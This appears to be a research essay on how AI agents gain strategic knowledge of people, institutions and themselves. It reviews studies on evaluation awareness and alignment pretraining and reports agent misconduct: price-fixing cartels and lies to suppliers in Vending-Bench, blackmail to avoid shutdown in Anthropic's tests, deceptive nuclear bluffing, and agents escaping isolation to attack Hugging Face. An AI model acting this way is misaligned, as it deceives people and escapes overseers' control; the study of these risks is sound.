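### What an agent can infer about its partner

Varying the environment doesn't always remove arbitrary conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found this in a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. An agent trained only on varied layouts did well with familiar partners, but with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar layouts it scored about half as much as the researchers' agent.

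Their agent trained with both kinds of variety, in many kitchens and with six partners at three levels of skill. It learned both to earn reward and to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's move. In tests with 73 people, in two kitchens where it had never trained, it scored higher than every other agent the researchers tried, including those from Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and cross-environment training.

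Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the agent's internal network activity, whether its partner was in an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy improved as a game went on. When the agent played with people, those the classifier rated as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, though the match was loose. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored well.

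The agent also behaved differently with different partners. In one situation, it could put an onion into either of two pots. With a well-trained partner, it usually chose the nearer pot and expected its partner to bring another onion. With a beginner, it tended to finish filling the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

Strategic skill learned from scratch can include a little knowledge about real people. Without any human data, the agent learned something that helped it judge a stranger's skill and adjust its plans accordingly. But the researchers found that its internal activity reflected a partner's general skill level more than what that partner intended to do.

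An agent can also misunderstand what its partner wants. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the kitchen has tomatoes as well as onions. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so partners trained to maximise the game's reward make only that, but a person who dislikes onions might make tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoiled such a person's plan because it had trained only with reward-maximising partners.

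It may also be easier to provide varied partners in a kitchen than in a larger world. Thirty-two partners can cover every combination of five two-way conventions, but thirty such conventions have more than a billion combinations. An agent doesn't have to see them all if it can learn to work out each convention separately. Still, Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games might require an unrealistically large number of partners. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues said that no method without human data had yet been competitive with people in large cooperative games.

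### What the games leave out

*Diplomacy* teaches an agent more about power than *Overcooked* does. Supply centres support armies, and armies capture more supply centres, so a good player has to represent how an early advantage grows and when neighbours will unite against it. This is a real strategic skill, but Austria in the game is only a set of locations and units, with no parliament, taxes or courts. Even the human games used to train Diplodocus wouldn't have taught an agent about these institutions, because they recorded only how people moved their units.

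*Overcooked* leaves out almost everything about the people who play it. Each player can only move in four directions, stand still or use an object, and the game has no wages, companies or universities. Zhang and colleagues recruited their players through the online platform Prolific and paid them about $19 an hour, after an ethics board had approved the study. A strategically aware agent would model at least some of these circumstances, including that its partner was there for the money and that the researchers could end the experiment.

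None of these experiments tests whether an agent that has learned to value supply centres would quickly learn to value money once it finds out what money does. It might, and supporters of game worlds could argue that this general skill matters more than the particular facts. The widest transfer in the experiments was to new kitchens with the same rules and reward, and even that required training in a huge number of kitchens.

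It is especially hard for an agent to learn about its operators from inside a game. In *Overcooked*, the agent sees its human partner as another cook, and its reward depends on what that cook does. But the researchers who choose the reward, update the weights and stop the training run never appear in the game, and nothing the agent does there affects them.

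## What pretrained models know about people, institutions and themselves

Unlike an agent in a game, a pretrained model has usually been trained on text about researchers, training runs and rewards before anyone gives it a task. If text supplies strategic knowledge, such a model should be able to predict how people behave, explain how institutions work and recognise its own situation. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but a high score doesn't show whether the knowledge came from text, later training or the prompt. Experiments that change the text a model is trained on give better evidence of where the knowledge came from.

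### Predicting how people respond

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. In such experiments, groups might read different messages and then answer the same questions. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would in each group, and took the difference between the groups' answers as its prediction of the effect.

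GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. It stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results. The correlation was lower for a second collection of 15 very large studies, but similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

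GPT-4 systematically overestimated how large the effects were. A correlation doesn't reveal this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. More capable models may be worse in this respect. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares simulated and real participants in 15 studies, using a standard measure of effect size:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

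Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average answers of the two groups, and $s$ is how much answers typically vary within a group. The average error in $d$ was 0.80 for a fairly small model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for three frontier models. In one study, a frontier model gave the same answer for every participant it simulated in the same group. Too little variation can inflate $d$ even when the averages are right. If the averages are 4.2 and 4.0, $d$ is 0.2 when $s$ is 1, but 2 when $s$ is 0.1.

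So a model can predict which message will persuade more people without accurately predicting how much people differ. An agent trying to get one particular official's approval would need to do both. Training on more data about individuals can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model further on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants. Its predictions for new studies came 26 per cent closer to the spread of human answers. Pretraining had evidently not taught the model everything it could learn about people from data.

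### Beliefs, parties and policies

The economist Steve Bickley warned, in response to the GPT-4 study, that predicting people's answers is not the same as understanding people. Strategic awareness mostly requires prediction, as long as it also works in unfamiliar situations. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe and want, give some reason to doubt that it does.

In the best-known of these tests, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look, a model has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on such tasks in one collection and beat them at understanding irony. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that on another collection, ToMBench, people scored 85.4 per cent and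 GPT-4 about ten points less. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes a harder version, where the model has to say what one character thinks another believes. Large models passed the original but did not always pass when researchers reworded it.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *CogToM* (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 items of 46 types. Performance still varied considerably between models, and their pattern of abilities differed from that of humans.

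Tests of institutional knowledge mostly cover what institutions have put in writing. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) describes one based on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare parties. The model receives a political proposition, a party and an election year, and must give the party's answer. The correct answers come from the parties themselves and cover four federal elections between 2013 and 2025. The test therefore measures a model's knowledge of politics separately from any political bias it has.

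*PolicyLLM* (2026) covers 721 Chinese and 603 American government policies, and one category of its questions is about how institutions put a policy into practice. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) describes a model developed in China that specialises in political and legal affairs. It reports that the model scored 87.35 on a test of practical tasks, compared with 81.25 for the next best model of similar size. The model's developers made the test themselves and had an interest in their model doing well on it.

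Official answers are useful, but an agent may also need to know what parties don't publish. For example, a party might publicly oppose a tax but accept it in coalition talks in exchange for a ministry. A model trained on decades of news about coalitions might predict this, but the Wahl-O-Mat test would not show whether it could.

### Recognising a test

Carlsmith's test questions also require a system to know about itself. Laine and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this with their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which has over 13,000 questions in seven task categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In one category, the model has to classify a short text as coming from a test of a model (evaluation) or from ordinary use (deployment).

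Needham and colleagues turned this task into a separate benchmark in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated it with 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from evaluations. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, chosen to suit that model, about whether it comes from a test. Its score for transcript $\tau$ is the share of answers that point to a test:

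$$P(\text{eval})(\tau)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

$K$ is the number of questions, and $v_k$ is 1 if answer $k$ points to a test and 0 if it points to ordinary use. If four out of five answers point to a test, the score is 0.8. The researchers then measure how often a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, counting ties as half. This figure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

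The best of the nine models that Needham and colleagues tested scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, which scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each commercial model family, the newest model scored highest.

Some of this may come from recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like ordinary use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The test also asks the model directly whether it is looking at an evaluation, and a model that answers correctly might never think of the question while doing a task.

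Developers now look for such thoughts and report them in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested it was considering whether it was being tested. In 6.5 per cent of individual turns, only the internal activity indicated this. The model said so in about 1 per cent.

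Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5, which the model doesn't always express. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution about its alignment results. Measurements of it can conflict: *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, reports that one measure rose for Claude Opus 4.8 compared with recent models while another fell.

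### Acting on something it has only read

All these models had been through several stages of training, so we can't tell from their scores at which stage they learned about tests. To find out, researchers first had to check that a model can act on something it has only read about. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant fact is in the training documents and not in the model's context (the prompt).

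Researchers trained existing models further on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One document might say that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The documents never showed Pangolin answering anything. They then asked the model in English how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. To pass, the model had to combine the two facts and answer in German without writing out its reasoning first.

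| What the model trained on | Best accuracy over the seven tasks |
|---|---|
| No descriptions | 2% |
| One description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times | 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description, with the chatbot's name in the question | 17% |
| The same, but with only the company or another alias in the question | 9% |

The researchers don't consider the difference between 2 and 6 per cent meaningful, so repetition alone didn't work. Even small models could recall the descriptions after training on paraphrases, but larger ones were better at acting on them. The models also had trouble reversing a fact. After training on a sentence that named someone as a town's mayor, a model didn't produce the name when given a sentence that began with the town.

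Important facts about power appear in ordinary text in thousands of forms and from many points of view, so pretraining may be more like training on the paraphrases than on the repeated sentence. But the chatbots' tasks were easy, such as answering in German, and the models could already do them after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a new skill from a description.

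Another of their experiments combined reading with reinforcement learning. A model wrote film reviews and received the reward

$$R(y)=\text{sentiment}(y)+10\cdot\text{is\_german}(y)$$

where $\text{sentiment}(y)$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how positive review $y$ is, and $\text{is\_german}(y)$ is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and asked for Pangolin's review. Models that had read about Pangolin soon wrote 88 per cent of their reviews in German and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models that had read everything except the documents about Pangolin never discovered the German bonus, and their reward levelled off at 0.94.

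The model would hardly ever have tried answering in German by chance, but it learned the idea from the documents, and the reward made it a habit. People who think strategic awareness comes from pretraining on human text expect strategic knowledge to enter an agent's plans in the same way. After training, the model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots, so it was no longer following the descriptions in the documents.

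### Removing one subject

These experiments added documents to a model after pretraining. Removing documents from the training data is a more direct way to find the source of a model's knowledge. If two models have the same design and the same amount of training, but only one was trained on text about a subject, a large gap between them on that subject must come from the missing documents. A high score from a single model can't show this, because the model might have learned the answer in later training or inferred it from the question.

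In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they discarded every document that contained at least two words from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, and replaced them with others to keep the total amount of training the same.

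The standard test of this knowledge offers four answers per question, but a model can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest. The researchers therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. When tested this way, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not merely suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 more steps on some 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, and they were still hard to reteach. The methods the researchers tried for suppressing knowledge a model already has soon stopped working when the model trained on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to weapons.

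The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in front of each question. They could still apply the missing facts once they had them, so an agent with a search engine could look up and use much of what its developers had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small number of documents. Most strategic knowledge comes from many more documents. Suppose 25,000 documents describe how to alter a virus, 100 million describe someone being overruled, bribed or dismissed, and a filter misses one in a hundred of each. The training data would still contain 250 documents of the first kind and a million of the second, and a million is plenty to learn from.

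A model may be able to infer what an AI would gain by preventing its own shutdown without having read about an AI doing so. It could know from history that deposed kings lose their armies, from novels that prisoners hide the keys, and from the news that companies stop working without electricity. To remove every premise of that inference from the training data, developers would have to remove most of what people have written about one another.

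### Models from before 1913

To keep knowledge of later periods out of a model, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly all of it came from books, with small additions such as parliamentary debates and court records. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompts asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 don't reliably remove later knowledge.

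Researchers tested TypewriterLM and similar models on events from 1700 to 2025. A model had to give the year and state a correct fact that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Last year of its text | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, after training on instructions | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900, after training on instructions | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
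| Talkie, before training on instructions | 1930 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Talkie, after training on instructions | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

Talkie is larger, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of text. These models all had little knowledge of history, and it stopped almost exactly where their text did. Even the exceptions support the idea that this knowledge came from the text. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of two later events, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to specific volumes. The library had dated these volumes by the year their series began, so the filter did not remove them.

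Low scores are harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote a common-sense test in old-fashioned prose, so that baking cookies, for example, became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54. A model trained on text up to 1913 may therefore understand more about power than it could show when asked about venture capital.

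Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's knowledge of events, not of power, so their results don't show how well it would do on Carlsmith's questions. Its training text has a lot about ministers losing office, companies going bankrupt and courts seizing property, but nothing about computers apart from what leaked through. I expect it would understand dismissal much better than shutdown, though it might do well on shutdown too if someone first explained what a computer was.

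A series of models whose training data ends at different dates could show when particular knowledge appears. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists one such series, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. For example, researchers could ask each version who had the power to dismiss a German chancellor and see whether the answer changes with the constitution.

### Changing what the text says about AI

The text most relevant to an AI's picture of itself is what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in how their training text covered AI. The first was trained on the usual text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI and of evil non-human characters removed. The other two were trained on the usual text plus millions of extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which described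 AIs misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. The misaligned action, which the model's developers wouldn't want, always brought some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The extra documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

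| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples carried over to new situations, but the effect of the bad examples didn't. Further training on instructions and preferences reduced the differences but didn't remove them. With a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained with the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on the usual text.

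This is strong evidence that pretraining text affects how a model expects an AI to act. It is weaker evidence about strategic knowledge, because a model can accept a shutdown and still understand what avoiding it would achieve. All four models may have understood the options equally well. The model trained on very little text about AI still chose the aligned action more often than chance, perhaps because its training text described people who behaved well under pressure.

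### Knowing that it is the one being described

Berglund and colleagues define a model as situationally aware if it knows how developers build and test models like it, recognises which stage it is in, and knows that this knowledge is about itself. They compare a model that knows about AI in general, but not that it is an AI, to an actor with amnesia who reads in a newspaper that the actor with his name needs daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realises that he is that actor.

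Pretraining text can supply most of a model's general knowledge about language models, since it includes papers on how they work and how people test them. It usually can't describe the new model itself, because people wrote the text before that model existed. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting documents, not for being right about itself. Berglund and colleagues pointed out that later training does reward a model for accurate statements about itself, but they were unsure how much new knowledge it gains at that stage. They thought self-knowledge might still emerge from pretraining alone, as part of an increasingly detailed picture of the world.

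Researchers have since compared models at different stages of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that tries to tell evaluations from real requests using only a model's internal activity. It already worked on models straight out of pretraining. Its accuracy rose significantly after the models were trained on examples of good responses, then changed little with further training. But real users write differently from people who design tests, so the classifier could have picked up that difference in style even if the models did not regard themselves as being tested.

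Later training has a larger effect on what models say. Li and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's test cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite work in which reinforcement learning meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 led it to reason about how it would be graded. Rewarding a model for passing tests gives it an incentive to work out what they measure, and it may be able to do so only because it has read about tests.

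The prompt can supply what training does not. A chatbot that gives its name, its maker and today's date may be repeating instructions that its developer put at the top of the conversation. Tice and colleagues' models, too, had to be told that they were AI assistants. A model might combine all of these sources to answer Carlsmith's question about shutdown in its own case. It could know from pretraining that a server stops without electricity, from later training that it is a language model running on servers, and from an email in its context that someone plans to switch off its server on Friday.

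## Whether pretrained agents use what they know

An agent may read in an email that someone will switch off its server on Friday and still go on sorting invoices. To be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, it must use what it knows when it plans. Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap when a model can state the right course of action but doesn't take it. They have looked for this gap in simple games, simulated and real shops, and simulated crises between states. In the summer of 2026, agents under test also acted against real organisations and people, which provided evidence nobody had planned to collect.

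### Calculating one move and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a task with no people in it. A model faces a row of coloured buttons, each of which pays random rewards around its own average, and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The best button so far is a safe choice, but one it has hardly tried might be better. A standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by scoring every button. In its usual form, the score of button $a$ is

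$$U_a=\bar r_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the agent has pressed it, $t$ is the total number of presses, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose $c=1$ and the agent has made 20 presses. A green button that it pressed 12 times for an average of 0.5 scores 1.00. A red button that it pressed twice for an average of 0.3 scores 1.52, so the rule chooses red. A button that the agent has never pressed counts as infinitely promising.

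The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculation identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. But even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent (64 per cent in the paper's introduction), it made a "greedy" choice, meaning that it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The greedy choice can differ from the right one only when the rule recommends a button the model has never pressed, so the model often worked out that it should try a new button but pressed a familiar one instead.

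An office agent with this habit might work out that the deputy director controls the budget, then write to its usual contact anyway. The habit matters for power because an agent usually has to do something new to get a new resource.

Gemma2 27B also explored too little when nobody asked it to use the rule. It tried about 65 per cent of the buttons when there were ten and 45 per cent when there were twenty. Without written reasoning, it tried only a quarter of the ten. A version with 2 billion weights had a different fault, choosing whichever button appeared repeatedly in the record of past presses. It did this 96 per cent of the time, however little reward the button gave. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this comes from pretraining, which trains a model to continue patterns.

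They then trained the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each press, and training strengthened the reasoning that had led to rewards. Both models improved. The smallest went from trying about 40 per cent of ten buttons to about half, and a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised this to 70 per cent. At noughts and crosses, it went from losing nearly every game against a perfect opponent to drawing.

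This fits the view that rewards turn knowledge into action, but the researchers didn't retrain Gemma2 27B, the model on which they had measured the gap. Methods other than rewards also worked. The smallest model did about as well as UCB after training to imitate records of UCB in use. Gemma2 27B almost matched UCB without further training when the researchers had it try every button once at the start, so it could use information but didn't explore enough to get it on its own.

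All of these models were small by 2025 standards. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave the same way but have not tested this.

### A vending machine and the FBI

Running a business takes far more knowledge of people than pressing buttons does. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agent had to find wholesalers, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined how many customers bought at a given price. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI testing company Andon Labs, chose the task partly because in many scenarios of dangerous AI, the AI has to acquire capital.

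They ran each model five times and had one person do the same job for five hours.

| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst final worth | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked what sold, noticed that sales rose at weekends and ordered accordingly. In its shortest run, it thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, so it couldn't stock the machine. It also misread its instructions and believed that ten days without a sale would end the business. It wrote to an imaginary executive team, gave formal notice of closure, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account.

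The agent in that run seems to have failed because it held a false belief about its own stock, not because it knew too little about institutions. It escalated the problem to executives, announced a closure in writing and reported unauthorised charges to the authorities, as people do. Nor did it simply run out of memory, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context filled up.

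The suppliers in this test were also language models, so an agent could do well without being good with people. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a test with human customers, Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods, including one of the cubes.

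Claudius could discuss these mistakes sensibly. When an employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense if 99 per cent of the customers were Anthropic staff, it agreed and said it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic blames this partly on weak memory tools, and speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius made some of its losses because it was trying to please customers, rather than because it failed to apply what it knew.

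For about a day, Claudius also claimed to be a person who would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When an employee reminded it that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff. A model can plan as though it were a person even if it would correctly answer a direct question about what it is.

Anthropic reports that the shop's loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase, when it had better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and additional machines in New York and London. Newer models also helped, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems. Because the model and the tools changed together, we can't tell from the profits how much better the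 model had become at using its knowledge.

### Cartels and dependent rivals

Andon Labs also made the simulation harder. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI, adds difficulties such as suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. In a variant called Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but agents in the later tests behaved very differently from Claudius.

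In February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, and in Arena it formed a price-fixing cartel, according to Futurism. Claude Fable 5 went further that June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan to sell stock to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", so it could dictate his prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

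The plan to control a rival's supplies meets Carlsmith's description on a very small scale. The agent represented how controlling the supplies would leave the rival dependent on it and forced to accept its prices, and it chose the deal for that reason. Hide-and-seek agents also learned to deny opponents a ramp, but only after losing many millions of games. Nothing suggests that Fable 5 needed repeated losses in the vending-machine task to learn the value of controlling supply.

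By August, Andon Labs had tested Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, while Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

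This is another knowing-doing gap only if the agent's aim was to obey the law. It was told to make money, and an agent that knowingly breaks the law for profit is using its knowledge of markets quite effectively. Claude Opus 4.8 did the opposite in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it joined cartels less often than its predecessors and deceived no one, but it also made less money. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have known less about cartels than earlier models did. A low score in a business test can therefore mean that an agent lacks knowledge, fails to use it, or declines to use it in profitable ways.

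Final balances don't show which of these possibilities is correct. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark published in October, notes that outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and adds separate measures of how they operate individual sites. Agents' written plans are more informative than their balances, though a plan may leave out some of what influenced the decision.

### Blackmail in a test

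In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested directly whether agents would plan against people. In its best-known scenario, an agent that manages a company's email discovers that an executive intends to shut it down and is hiding an affair. The agent can accept the shutdown, argue against it, or threaten to reveal the affair.

Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to blackmail, spy for a competitor or cause similar harm when they faced obstacles to their goals, according to passages from a post about the tests reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic attributed this behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion.

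To make the threat, an agent has to connect several facts that the emails don't connect. The executive has the authority to order the shutdown and can still change his mind before the deadline. He has a reason to give in because he would lose something if the affair became known. Most of this is ordinary knowledge of people, which the agent applied to its own case. That comes close to Carlsmith's question about what would happen if a system tried to stop humans from turning it off.

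The scenario was contrived. The researchers gave the agent a secret, a deadline and a way to send emails, a setup familiar from thrillers. The model might have continued the story as a novelist would, or guessed that it was in a test. This mostly leaves open how often agents would do the same, and whether they would do it outside a test. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. There is less reason to doubt that agents can work out what leverage is and how to use it, because the agent still had to solve the problem. The scenario can't show whether an agent would notice such an opportunity among thousands of dull emails.

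Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere have since tested agents in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower depends on institutional knowledge as much as blackmail does, because an agent has to know who would investigate a complaint and what they would want to see.

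### Reading an opponent in a nuclear crisis

Unlike the scripted executive in the blackmail scenario, an opponent that also plans can adapt to the agent's behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000 that the models didn't see.

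The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself. The last column is the average distance between a model's forecasts and its opponents' actual moves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Forecast error without a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 |

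Claude Sonnet 4 used its reputation to its advantage. When little was at stake, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict neared nuclear use, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 did something similar in one game with a deadline. After many turns of restraint, it launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident built into the game turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened.

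These plans require a player to represent what its opponent has seen and will conclude, because a bluff works only if the opponent believes it. Earlier work had found much less of this reasoning. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models playing through a US-China crisis failed to take meaningful account of differences between opponents.

The models also failed in ways that look like the knowing-doing gap. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game, even though it forecast its opponents' moves almost as accurately as Claude Sonnet 4 did. The comparison is rough because the two faced different opponents, and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", but it kept playing the same way. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. It was in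 a different situation but presumably knew no more about deterrence, so a single test can badly underestimate how much of its knowledge a model will use.

Models can also misread an opponent that thinks differently. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signaled to a lack of self-control, and didn't consider that the habit might be deliberate. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, although history and the literature on diplomacy contain many examples of leaders who gave ground to avoid a war.

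Nobody told the models to deceive, but players had to choose a signal and an action separately, which encourages them to consider making the two different. Each model also had to reason about its opponent's intentions and credibility before it moved. Payne is therefore only partly right to describe the deception as spontaneous and the assessments as unprompted. The experiment is good evidence that models can plan around another player's beliefs when the procedure makes them think about those beliefs. The games can't show whether models do this without the procedure. They also can't show how well the models would read a human leader, because every opponent was another language model.

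### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents planned around other parties without any such procedure. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when agents meant to be isolated from the internet broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models had reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings that its models were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

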